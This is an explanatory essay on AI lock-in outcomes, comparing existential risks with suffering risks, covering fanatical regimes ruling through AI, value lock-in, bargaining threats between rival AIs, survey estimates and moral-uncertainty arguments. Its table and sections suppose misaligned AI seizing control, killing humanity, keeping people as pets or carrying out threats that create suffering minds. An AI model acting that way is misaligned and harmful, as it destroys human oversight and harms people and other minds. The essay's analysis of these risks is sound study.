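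DiGiovanni accepts that alignment would reduce the chance that an uncontrolled AI filled space with suffering workers, and that it would give people more time to decide how to settle space safely. But he thinks the possible harms make it unlikely that alignment work is "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. This is weaker than claiming that alignment work makes s-risks worse. The overall effect of alignment work depends on how often an indifferent AI would cause vast suffering, compared with an AI that was nearly aligned or that obeyed the wrong people, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

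## Which AI lock-ins are existential risks, which are s-risks, and which are both?

AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects without causing vast suffering, cause vast suffering without ruining those prospects, or do both. The table sorts seven such outcomes, all permanent or nearly so. It uses an exchange rate of 1, counts the loss of at least half the future's expected value as existential, and assumes the future would otherwise have gone well.

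| Locked-in outcome | Mechanism | Who suffers | Category | Moral assumption that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI kills everyone and fills space with structures that feel nothing | The AI takes all resources for a worthless goal | The people it kills, briefly | Existential only | Suffering weighs so heavily that the human future was not worth having: neither |
| A misaligned AI kills everyone and fills space with suffering minds | The AI finds suffering workers or simulations useful | Digital minds | Both | Suffering in software does not matter: existential only |
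| An AI keeps humans as pets | The AI controls the future and keeps people comfortable on Earth | Nobody on a large scale | Existential only | Only the quality of lives matters, and neither their number nor their freedom: neither |
| A fanatical regime rules everyone through AI and punishes its enemies | The rulers want their enemies to suffer, and the AI obeys | Anyone the regime considers evil | Both | The victims deserve it: s-risk only |
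| Fanatics hold 1% of space, and everyone else flourishes | Other powers cannot or will not intervene | The fanatics' victims | S-risk only | Suffering counts about 50 times as much as happiness: both |
| AI serves present human values, and humans flourish | People want things whose production causes suffering | Animals or digital minds | S-risk only | Animal or digital suffering counts heavily: both |
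| Two rival AIs divide space, and one carries out a threat | Bargaining fails | Minds that one AI creates to hurt the other | Both, narrowly | The threatening AI's own projects have value: s-risk only |

### When a misaligned AI takes over

A superintelligent AI is arguably "Earth-originating intelligent life", so killing every human might not meet the half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk that requires such life to be annihilated. The outcome is still existential under the other half, which covers lost potential, since a universe of lifeless machinery realises none of the potential he had in mind. Someone who expected the human future to be worse than nothing would see no loss of value, although Bostrom's 2013 definition counts every premature extinction as existential.

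Whether the machines can suffer is partly a factual question. Speakers in an 80,000 Hours discussion of digital minds consider minds that are conscious but never feel good or bad, and minds that act in sophisticated ways but have no experiences. A galaxy with only these kinds of minds would contain no suffering. Even if scientists settled the facts, people could still disagree about how much suffering in software matters compared with suffering in a human or an animal.

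An AI might also create happy minds. If it killed everyone and then produced happiness and suffering in the proportions of Daniel's universe, a classical utilitarian who used an exchange rate of 1 would consider this a borderline existential catastrophe, since classical utilitarians do not mind whose happiness it is. Someone who thinks that only humans, or successors they chose, can fulfil humanity's potential would say that all of that potential was lost.

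Whether an AI keeping humans as pets would be an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity could otherwise have achieved. If the AI looked after people on Earth for a billion years, they could live all of the 10^16 lives in Bostrom's most cautious estimate. By that standard, they could lose only freedom and achievement. But if humanity could have had the 10^52 lives in his larger estimate, the pets would have only one in 10^36 of them. The outcome would also be an s-risk if the AI treated enough people as badly as farmers treat battery hens.

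### Fanatics who control AI

David Althaus's article with Gloor on astronomical suffering was mainly about AI that is indifferent to suffering. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay by Althaus and co-authors (February 2026), is about people who want others to suffer. It suggests that the worst futures may come from AI that obeys such people.

Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism by a "fanatical triad" of characteristics. Fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs and their morality, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including brutal violence. The most dangerous fanatics have all three characteristics to a high degree. A "Bayesian Nazi", who held Nazi beliefs but was open to evidence, might still change his mind. Martin Luther King had strong moral convictions but was not a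 fanatic in this sense, because he was open to evidence and opposed violence.

#### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

The essay's main historical finding is that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Althaus and his co-authors made this classification themselves, ranking events of intentional mass killing by death toll and judging whether fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes of each. The two exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers. The ten events killed about 181 million people, 68% of the deaths in all 116 events since 1800 that killed more than 100,000 people.

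Several choices affect the count. The list divides the Second World War into three entries. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but excludes the roughly 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and the 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800. If the ranking adjusted for world population growth, the Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the list and reduce the score to seven out of ten. The co-authors say that they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications, but are confident that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence in the period.

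They exclude unintended deaths because they want evidence about what people value for its own sake. They think better technology will make the future depend less on accidents and more on what powerful people want. The restriction makes sense for studying deliberate cruelty, but the finding therefore can't show that fanaticism is more dangerous than indifference. Technology has greatly reduced deaths from infectious disease, but it has also made factory farming possible, a case of indifference that they call arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time.

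#### Who would want to create a hell?

To cause astronomical suffering, someone would have to keep their enemies alive and in pain, not just kill them. To find out how many people approve of this in principle, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One statement in the survey was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

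They counted only people who agreed with this, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved such treatment. Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. People who wanted to create hell tended to score somewhat higher on measures of sadism and fanaticism.

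These results are weak evidence about what anyone would do. The participants were not a representative sample, many of them gave inconsistent answers, and some may have clicked through the questions to earn more per hour. Approving of a hell in a survey also has no consequences. But 1% of today's eight billion people is 80 million, and a regime that kept that many people in agony for a billion years would cause 8 × 10^16 years of suffering, equal to 8% of all the years of human life in Bostrom's most cautious estimate. A regime that could copy its victims as software could cause far more.

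#### Why the rulers might never change their minds

AI could help any ruler, fanatical or not, suppress rebellion and avoid the problem of succession. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds an argument about why a fanatical ruler would keep his values.

Some people hope that AI could serve what a person would want after learning more and thinking longer, but a fanatic might then want much the same things he wants now. He may believe that no new knowledge could improve on a holy book, and the person he wishes he were may be even more devout and unyielding. To change his mind, he would have to accept that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities. An AI serving his interests might spare him that discovery and try to make the world fit his beliefs. AI that followed written principles would be safer, but only if fanatics had no part in choosing the principles.

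The suffering also might not end when the regime ran out of enemies. Members of fanatical movements often compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments, as they did in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror. This competition could keep widening the definition of an enemy, continually giving the regime new people to punish.

Permanent world rule by such a regime would be both an existential catastrophe and a suffering catastrophe. The fanatics could not deny that their victims were suffering, because that would be the point of the punishment. But if they thought the suffering was deserved and therefore good, they would deny that their rule was an existential catastrophe, because they would believe that humanity had fulfilled its potential.

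#### One per cent of the universe

Althaus and his co-authors think that fanatics are more likely to disappear than to rule the world, because fanatics reject useful evidence, quarrel with one another and drive away talented people. In early 2026, fanatics clearly governed only three authoritarian states, with about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Althaus and his co-authors worry more about an intermediate outcome, in which fanatics permanently control a small part of space. They cite a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 74% chance that transformative AI will leave several powers in place instead of one.

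Other powers might decide that intervention isn't worth the losses, especially if defence is easier than attack. North Korea's economy is tiny, but the damage it could do in a war has helped deter attempts to overthrow its government. People might also oppose intervention on principle, or doubt that digital victims could suffer.

Suppose that each unit of resources can produce one unit of either happiness or suffering, and that a universe filled with happiness would be worth 100 units. If fanatics fill 1% of space with suffering and everyone else fills the remaining 99% with happiness, the future is worth 99 − *r*, where *r* is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. If *r* is 1, the future is worth 98, so humanity has lost only 2% of its potential. The loss reaches half when *r* is 49. For most people, then, this is an s-risk but not an existential risk.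 It is an especially clear s-risk for anyone who expected a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, because there is about ten thousand times as much suffering as they expected.

#### What the critics said

One reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. The Mongols wanted an empire and did not consider their enemies evil, so abolishing fanaticism, he wrote, would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. He thought an imbalance of power was the more important cause, which also allowed European colonisers to overwhelm people with weaker weapons.

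The reply was that conquerors like Genghis Khan have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and can usually strike a bargain, and that wars between equals are often the most destructive, whereas the period of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 was unusually peaceful. On this view, the values of whoever holds power matter most. The critic answered that values can change, so a benevolent power remains safe only if others are strong enough to restrain it.

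Both sides have a point, but about different risks. Spreading power widely makes a permanent world tyranny, which would be a catastrophe of both kinds, less likely. But it also makes it easier for fanatics to keep control of 1% of space, where they could cause astronomical suffering without ruining the future as a whole. To prevent this, the essay suggests a law for all of space against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being, which someone would need enough power to enforce.

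Another critic, a sociologist, argued that danger also comes from worldviews that seem moderate and rational to the people who hold them. Her example was the massacre of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which the United States supported while presenting itself as the defender of freedom. The reply was that American support came from fanatical anti-communism and betrayed liberal principles. Other readers noted that communists excuse Stalin in much the same way. The exchange also raises a doubt about the historical finding that eight of the ten worst atrocities involved fanaticism. That finding is less surprising if "fanaticism" can describe the worst actions of a liberal democracy as well as those of a totalitarian state.

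### AI that preserves today's values

An AI that is neither misaligned nor controlled by a cruel ruler could still cause astronomical suffering. Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that discussions of AI safety have overlooked AI that is no longer under human control but still pursues the values of present-day society. Those values give little priority to preventing suffering, so an AI that followed them could make today's moral blind spots "durable features of the future".

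They divide AI-driven suffering into three categories: human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI "aligned with flawed values". The last category includes AI that expands factory farming, spreads wild animal suffering, creates artificial minds that suffer as a by-product, or multiplies human lives with severe, chronic pain. An AI might also maximise something people care about, such as economic growth, and neglect suffering because nobody had told it to measure suffering.

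Leighton and Veldran cover much more than s-risks. Their examples of misuse include unemployment, addictive products and intrusive monitoring of workers, which can all be serious without being existential or astronomical in scale. They also list the "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life, presumably by an AI designed to end suffering by the surest means. That would be an existential catastrophe but not a suffering catastrophe, and on some suffering-focused views it would not be a loss.

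A future that is good for humans might still count as an existential catastrophe because of the suffering of farm animals. People now kill about nine land animals for meat per person per year. At that rate, they would kill about 9 × 10^18 animals over the 10^18 years of human life in Bostrom's cautious estimate. Suppose all those years of human life are happy. If each animal suffered enough to outweigh about 40 days of happy human life, the animals' suffering would cancel all the human happiness. If each outweighed about 20 days, it would cancel half. Someone who gives animals that much weight would move this future from "s-risk only" to "both", while someone who gives them no moral weight would see nothing wrong with it.

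The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that people working on AI governance rarely mention animals, and when they do, they usually treat them as a resource for humans or part of an ecosystem. The Center warns that AI could lock in values or systems that make animal suffering more intense, longer or harder to reverse. The danger would be smaller if meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from animals.

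Digital minds might be worse off than animals, because people could want them to work. Even making such minds safe could harm them, if developers trained them with something like pain, deceived them or deleted the ones that misbehaved.

The argument is strongest if AI treats present values as fixed. An AI built to please people in 1700, for example, might have protected the slave trade. But many people also value learning from their mistakes, and an AI that accounted for this would leave room for moral progress. Leighton and Veldran recommend responsible human control over AI, assessments of its effect on suffering, and international cooperation based on compassionate values. Human control doesn't remove a moral blind spot shared by the people in control, but it leaves open the possibility that they will notice it.

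### Threats between rival AIs

Suffering can also follow when one AI threatens to create it and bargaining fails. Suppose two AIs each control half of space, and neither can conquer the other. One shares human values and fills its half with happiness. The other doesn't share those values and demands more territory. It commits to using 1% of its own half to create suffering if the first AI refuses. The first AI refuses, and the second carries out its threat. If a wholly happy universe is worth 100 units, this one contains 50 units of happiness and half a unit of suffering. This future is worth 49.5 units if one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness.

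This just meets the standard of losing half the future's value but falls far short of a 90% standard. Nearly all of the loss comes from the other AI owning half of space and using it for nothing of value, and only half a unit comes from the suffering itself. Preventing the threat would therefore prevent the suffering catastrophe but recover hardly any of humanity's lost potential. A larger conflict, in which the AIs kept carrying out threats or used up most of their resources fighting, would be a clearer example of both an existential risk and an s-risk.

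Human fanatics could make such conflicts more likely. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that people tend to believe fanatics' threats but not their promises, which makes it hard to reach a peaceful agreement with them. Fanatics may also consider some things too sacred to divide or trade.

### How likely are these outcomes?

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed people who planned to attend. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

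This group is a biased sample of experts, since people who think the danger is small are less likely to work on it or attend such a meeting. One critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

Respondents also differed in how they understood the question. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which he thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. It is also unclear whether the question covers a fanatical regime that rules through AI, since some humans would then have more power than ever. When the survey asked about resources, it treated AI-enabled takeover by humans as a separate topic, and 43 of the 59 respondents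 wanted more resources for that topic.

Even if everyone had understood the question in the same way, the 25% figure would not tell us how likely astronomical suffering is. It combines a universe of lifeless machinery, one full of suffering minds, and an Earth of well-kept pets. It also excludes futures in which humans keep control and flourish while other beings suffer. Let *a* be the chance of astronomical suffering if humanity dies out or loses power by 2100, and *b* the chance if it does neither. The total probability of astronomical suffering is then

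0.25*a* + 0.75*b*

The table gives three pairs of beliefs that are all consistent with the median answer.

| *a* | *b* | Suffering with extinction or disempowerment | Suffering without either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.075% | 0.325% |
| 40% | 1% | 10% | 0.75% | 10.75% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.25% | 15% | 15.25% |

Someone with the beliefs in the last row should worry more about s-risks than about extinction leading to suffering, and could reduce most of the danger only by improving futures in which humanity keeps control. Someone with the beliefs in the middle row should focus on preventing AI takeovers that create suffering minds. Their survey answers would not show which of these sets of beliefs they held.

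Older estimates have the same problem. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports a survey that asked machine learning researchers to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI. The median researcher gave 5% to the worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which would include both painless extinction and permanent, extreme suffering. In Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates, the main list for AI runs from 0.05% to 50%, but some entries measure extinction and others measure existential catastrophe, very bad outcomes or lost expected value. None of them gives a separate probability for astronomical suffering.

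Published probability estimates for s-risks alone are hard to find, and writers more often compare s-risks with other risks. Daniel argued in his 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. These judgements are compatible because DiGiovanni's covers only the worst s-risks, but converting either into a reliable percentage would require a probability for each of the conditions involved.

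Researchers could survey people for those probabilities directly. They have already asked specialists how likely each of five AI scenarios would be, given that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. With the same method, they could estimate *a* by asking about suffering, and *b* by adding a question about futures in which humanity kept control. The answers would still be guesses, but they would be about s-risks specifically.

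The survey about hell cannot fill the gap, because it measured attitudes, not the chance that anyone will act on them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one person gains lasting control of the world through AI, a 12% chance that this person wants to create a hell, and a 10% chance that someone who wants one would actually build it. The chance of all three is 0.06%. The 5% and 10% are invented, and the 12% is roughly the survey's result for the United States and Britain. Even the 12% may be wrong here, since people who seize power are rarely typical of the population.

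## Which risk comes first on different moral views?

Two people can agree on how likely every kind of future is and still disagree about which risk to reduce first. In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor explain this by comparing work against extinction to buying lottery tickets, each a possible future. A tiny share of the tickets are utopias on almost any moral view. The better tickets hold vast happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, and the bad ones hold suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets but often does little to change what is on them.

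On this account, buying tickets is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is greater than one's normative exchange rate. The table shows the value of an invented lottery with a ratio of 100 to 1, at exchange rates of 10 and 1,000, with extinction counted as zero.

| Kind of future | Tickets out of 100 | Happiness on each | Suffering on each | Value at a rate of 10 | Value at a rate of 1,000 |
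|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | 20 | 450 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Mixed | 20 | 50 | 2 | 30 | −1,950 |
| Bad | 60 | 0 | 1 | −10 | −1,000 |
| Average | | 100 | 1 | 90 | −900 |

At a rate of 10, the average ticket is worth 90 and preventing extinction is clearly good. At a rate of 1,000, it is worth −900, and the mixed futures are the worst because they contain the most suffering. Sixty of the hundred tickets are bad at either rate, so the positive average at a rate of 10 depends mostly on the 20 utopias. Althaus and Gloor similarly say that most of the expected happiness in the real future comes from a few unlikely scenarios, so the median future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

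Even if preventing extinction is good, reducing suffering may do more good. Suppose the same money could either raise the chance of survival by one percentage point or remove 1% of the suffering from the futures in which people survive. If survival is already very likely, the first is worth 0.01 × (100 − *r*), where *r* is the exchange rate, and the second is worth about 0.01 × *r*. Preventing extinction therefore does more good if *r* is below 50, and if *r* is between 50 and 100, both are good but reducing suffering does more. Althaus and Gloor expect s-risk work to offer some unusually cheap opportunities because so few people do it, in which case reducing suffering would do more good even at some rates below 50.

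Few real projects affect only humanity's odds of survival. A more stable world would improve both those odds and the quality of what follows, whereas disaster shelters might save humanity but leave it with worse values and more dangerous arms races. The comparison to buying tickets fits AI especially badly, since a misaligned AI that killed everyone might still settle space. In a 2018 essay on priorities for people mainly concerned with preventing bad outcomes, Gloor concluded that AI alignment was probably good from their point of view, particularly if researchers took care to avoid the worst failures.

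He was less positive about work on pandemics and nuclear war. He thought it at least 80% likely that such a catastrophe would merely delay space settlement, so preventing all of them would make settlement only 10 to 20% more likely. A civilisation that had to rebuild would probably be somewhat worse than ours, which counts in favour of prevention. He still tentatively concluded that, for someone who cares mainly about suffering, the added risk from settlement outweighs this benefit.

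### The case for expecting a good future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that most people should consider reducing extinction risk worthwhile, even though the future could turn out badly. They assume that welfare adds up across individuals and that an additional happy life makes the world better. They focus on futures with space settlement because those contain nearly all the beings expected to exist.

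Simply projecting today's world onto other planets doesn't clearly show whether the future would be good. There are about 10,000 wild vertebrates for every human, and many of them may have bad lives. In one such model, the future is good if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, and nobody knows how to choose between these measures. A brain with a million times as many neurons as another counts a million times as much by the first measure but only a thousand times as much by the second.

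They put more trust in an argument about intentions. Powerful people in the future might want what we would want after careful reflection, things we consider neutral, or exactly what we consider bad. The last seems unlikely because so many other goals are possible. If some people use their resources to create happy minds and hardly anyone uses them to create miserable ones, the deliberate effects should be good on balance.

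However, most of the s-risks people discuss are side effects, and a civilisation with harmless goals could still use suffering workers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this but reply, much as Shulman does, that a little benevolence could outweigh a lot of indifference, because minds designed for happiness would produce far more of it than minds designed for work. They conclude that space settlement has negative expected value only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing bad things. This is reasonable at an exchange rate near 1, but they give no figure for the ratio of happiness to suffering, so their argument does not show how high the rate would have to be to make the expected value negative.

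They also have an argument aimed at pessimists. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle our part of the universe. We have some reason to expect their values to be further from ours. Suppose there is a 50% chance that others would replace us and that their future would look like the mixed tickets in the table. At an exchange rate of 1,000, extinction is then worth half of −1,950, or −975. This is worse than the −900 expected from human survival, so the pessimist should now want humanity to survive. At a rate of 10, extinction is worth 15 instead of zero, so the advantage of survival falls only from 90 to 75.

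The 50% chance of replacement and the mixed future are invented, and the pessimist's verdict depends on both. If the chance were 40%, extinction would be worth −780 and the pessimist would again prefer it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that we can only guess whether another civilisation would be more or less compassionate than ours. They add that humans might one day relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, though Gloor thinks this is unlikely to matter much because the observable universe appears to be empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and international cooperation. Overall, they judge such efforts neutral on some moral views and extremely good on others.

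### Two replies

In a later EA Forum post, Konstantin Pilz, Aaron Bergman, Jac Liew, Hasan Asim and an unnamed co-author gave reasons to doubt this conclusion. They wrote it for a "red teaming" exercise, in which participants look for weaknesses in an influential claim. They say they chose their side before doing much research and knew little about the subject when they began.

Bergman challenges the assumption that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. He would refuse a week of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness he was offered in return, and he thinks a perfectly rational and selfish person would too. Karnofsky had argued that a modest benefit can justify a small enough risk of something arbitrarily horrible, using the example of a tiny chance of dying young. Bergman objects that death takes away something good, whereas torture adds something bad. This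 is a fair criticism of the example, but Karnofsky could have made the same argument using the tiny risk of agonising burns that people accept when they drive to a party.

The unnamed co-author tried to make the strongest case that extinction might be good, then rejected it. The expected value of the future depends mostly on extreme outcomes, in which a very powerful AI deliberately produces as much value or as much suffering as it can. The co-author found it very hard to imagine anyone building an AI to maximize suffering, but the survey about creating a hell gives some reason to find this easier to imagine.

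DiGiovanni's critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz is more thorough. He objects to their assumption that happiness and suffering simply add up, because it leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has a billion extremely happy people, with 100 units of happiness each. In a second world, ten billion people have 100 units of pure suffering each, and everyone else has a life barely worth living, with one unit of happiness. If one unit of happiness outweighs one unit of suffering, the second world is better as long as it has more than 1.1 trillion of these barely happy people. Requiring 1,000 units of happiness per unit of suffering only raises that number to about a thousand trillion.

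Any finite exchange rate has this consequence. The view that no amount of mild happiness outweighs extreme suffering avoids it, but then the number of happy lives at stake would hardly ever affect what one should do, because almost every decision carries some tiny chance of causing extreme suffering. DiGiovanni accepts that every theory about the value of populations has implications that are hard to believe. He concludes that people should be quite uncertain between these theories, and therefore less confident that preventing extinction is good.

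He also doubts that good intentions will prevent suffering on a large scale. Someone in 1921 who trusted moral progress to prevent any great increase in the suffering humans cause would not have foreseen factory farming. Digital minds may get even less sympathy than farm animals because they are stranger to us. And most people might knowingly accept great suffering in exchange for a much larger amount of happiness. Descendants who shared our values perfectly could therefore still create a future that a suffering-focused person would consider worse than nothing.

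### Can the survivors correct their mistakes?

Someone who is unsure whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, so that wiser people can decide later. Extinction is irreversible, but survivors could choose not to settle space if they found it would do more harm than good. This is the argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz include in their case the possibility that future people will decide against settling space, but give it little weight. Those people would have to understand the consequences of settlement better than we do, care enough to give up its economic rewards, and coordinate well enough to stop any group from leaving. This would take more than a small improvement on our present abilities. People that wise and unselfish would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway.

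Suppose careful altruists and careless rulers are equally likely to end up in control. Settlement would go badly one time in ten under the altruists and half the time under the careless rulers, and each bad outcome has a value of −100. The expected harm is 5 units from the altruists and 25 from the careless rulers. The altruists would foresee the bad outcomes and choose not to settle in those cases, which would prevent 5 units of harm. The careless rulers would go ahead, so 25 of the 30 units would remain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value had a 90% chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9, and found an option value of only 0.07.

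*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an EA Forum post, collects several versions of this objection. Gloor argues that leaving the decision to our descendants protects us only if careful and compassionate people are in charge, which is when we need protection least. Rozendal's thesis section, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, similarly argues that option value depends on a future humanity being able and motivated to change course.

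A lock-in removes one or both of these conditions. A fanatical world dictator could end the suffering he caused but would not want to, and his subjects, who would want to end it, would lack the power. Under a misaligned AI, people might survive for millions of years without ever making another important decision. Lock-in can also happen without a ruler. DiGiovanni points out that if settlers leave for distant stars before humanity agrees on its values, the distances between them may prevent later joint decisions.

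One reader of the post doubted that waiting would help even if people kept control, because many humans have values he considers horrifying. He wrote that it would not be very reassuring if AI systems that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips first paused to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Another reader noted that keeping options open includes the option of creating a disaster.

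These objections leave some option value. Gloor allows that our descendants may discover new considerations and could reduce whatever risks of suffering remained after long reflection. He considers this a substantial reason to prevent extinction for someone who thinks it fairly likely that creating happiness matters as much as preventing suffering. He does not think it is enough for someone who gives that view a probability of only a few per cent. The objections apply only to survival as a way of keeping options open. Preventing a permanent dictatorship also keeps options open, and does so for people who would otherwise have none.

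### Moral uncertainty and cooperation

Few people are certain of their own exchange rate. The obvious response is to calculate the value of the future on each moral view and take an average, weighted by how plausible each view seems. But suppose someone is 80% confident in a rate of 10 and 20% confident in a rate of 1,000. Using the lottery in the table, the average is

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−900) = −108

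and extinction looks preferable. This calculation treats a unit of happiness as equally important on both views. One could just as well treat a unit of suffering as equally important, by dividing each value by its exchange rate. The two values become 9 and −0.9, and the average is

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = 7.02

so survival looks preferable. The person's beliefs are the same in both calculations, and nothing in either moral view determines which unit to use.

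Althaus and Gloor recommend a different method, an imaginary "moral parliament". Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. They do not need a common unit, because each delegate judges proposals by a single view. Here, delegates for the view with a rate of 10 would hold 80 of the 100 seats and could insist on preventing extinction. The 20 suffering-focused delegates could offer their votes on other questions in return for funding to reduce s-risks. They would also find allies, since delegates for almost every view would oppose astronomical suffering, even if they had other priorities. Althaus and Gloor therefore expect a moral parliament to devote significant resources to s-risks.

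They make a similar case for cooperation between people. They say those who want to reduce s-risks should compromise with those who want humanity to flourish across the cosmos, and add to their efforts instead of opposing them. This is partly out of respect for other people's values, and partly because they think both groups have more to fear from people who do not care about the long-term future, and from competition that nobody controls, than from each other.

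Gloor gives an example of why fighting would be foolish. Two altruists agree that creating happiness is a tenth as important as preventing suffering, but one is optimistic about the future and the other has become pessimistic after reading new arguments. They discuss it and still disagree. If each tried to sabotage the other's work, much of their effort would cancel out, and either might change their mind the following year.

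DiGiovanni rejects any attempt to make extinction more likely, although he doubts that preventing it is good in expectation. Such an attempt could cause other global catastrophes, and it would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and betray people with different values. It would also require far more confidence in one moral theory than anyone should have. He suggests that people with different views work together to improve the future's course and prevent existential catastrophes other than extinction.

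People focused on preventing extinction and people focused on preventing suffering can cooperate most easily when one project serves both aims, as AI safety work may. When the aims conflict, the two sides have to bargain, and the larger group has less need to compromise. Most people who have studied the question seem to care strongly about preventing extinction, so the suffering-focused side has more to gain if both sides make a habit of treating each other fairly.

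### Who bears the risk?

Exchange rates make the choice a matter of adding up good and bad. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025) instead asks whether it is acceptable to expose some individuals to a risk so that others may benefit.

He thinks that imposing a risk is especially hard to justify if the possible harm is extreme, the victims have not consented, and somebody else would benefit. It is even harder to justify if the gain is a "pure benefit", one that does not relieve anything bad. For example, a driver may reasonably put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not merely to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

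Knutsson argues that settling space to create happy lives resembles the drive for pleasure. Future victims cannot consent. A terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different individuals, so the victims would never have had a chance at the happiness that was supposed to justify the gamble. Knutsson also doubts that a lack of happy lives is a loss. He says a lifeless planet is not a disaster and will not become one by remaining lifeless.

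He divides the harm of extinction into parts. The deaths and suffering of existing people are "personal disasters", which he would treat like those in any other mass death. He thinks ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them, and that the end of the species adds no separate moral concern. He does not accept that a species or civilisation is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes several recent theorists who disagree and think that humanity's existence has a value beyond the welfare of future people.

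Knutsson concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Helping the victims of a war of aggression to recover and defend themselves, for example, easily passes this test, because it relieves suffering now and may discourage later wars that could lead to extinction or astronomical suffering. He also recommends encouraging compassion, caution and contentment, since contented people may feel less need to fill the universe.

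Taken strictly, the rule could forbid a vaccine that would save humanity from a pandemic, because survivors might one day settle space and cause suffering there. But his comparison with the drive to hospital seems to permit the vaccine, because preventing billions of deaths is not a pure benefit. The word "generally" allows such exceptions, but he does not say how large a risk to future beings would be acceptable to save the people alive today.

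The deaths that extinction would cause matter a great deal even to someone who sees no value in creating happy people. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction at the time of writing would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths, so a project that lowered its probability by one in a million would have saved 7,600 lives in expectation. A person with this view could prioritize preventing extinction when considering people alive now, and reducing s-risks when considering those not yet born.

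### From survival to the quality of the future

Many people who hold none of these suffering-focused views also pay less attention to extinction than they once did. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, writes that ten years ago longtermists, who consider the distant future a major moral priority, mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. Now they worry much more about outcomes that people would survive, such as a small group using AI to take permanent power.

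She suggests three reasons. AI systems have turned out to understand human wishes better than many people expected, which makes an AI with completely alien goals seem less likely. AI progress has been gradual enough for ambitious people to plan how to exploit it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. And she thinks the American government is less willing to regulate AI for safety, and less respectful of the separation of powers, than one might have expected. But she suspects that some of the change is social. A concentration of power seems plausible to far more people than extinction does, so talking about power attracts allies.

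MacAskill, commenting on the post, argued that AI safety was never really about extinction. He expects someone from Earth to reach the stars whether humans or AI systems are in charge, so the question is who will guide that future. He thinks the human species would have a better than even chance, perhaps 80%, of surviving past 2100 even if AI took power from it. Present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so an AI would need only a very slight motive to spare some people. If a pandemic killed everyone, another technological species would probably evolve.

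MacAskill therefore puts the chance of an event before 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at below 1%. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at above 50%. Which risk comes first also depends on how large those changes would be. A 1% chance of losing everything lowers the future's expected value by 1%, and so does a 50% chance of losing 2% of that value. MacAskill's argument succeeds if the typical change is much larger than 2% and people can influence it about as much as they can influence the risk of losing everything.

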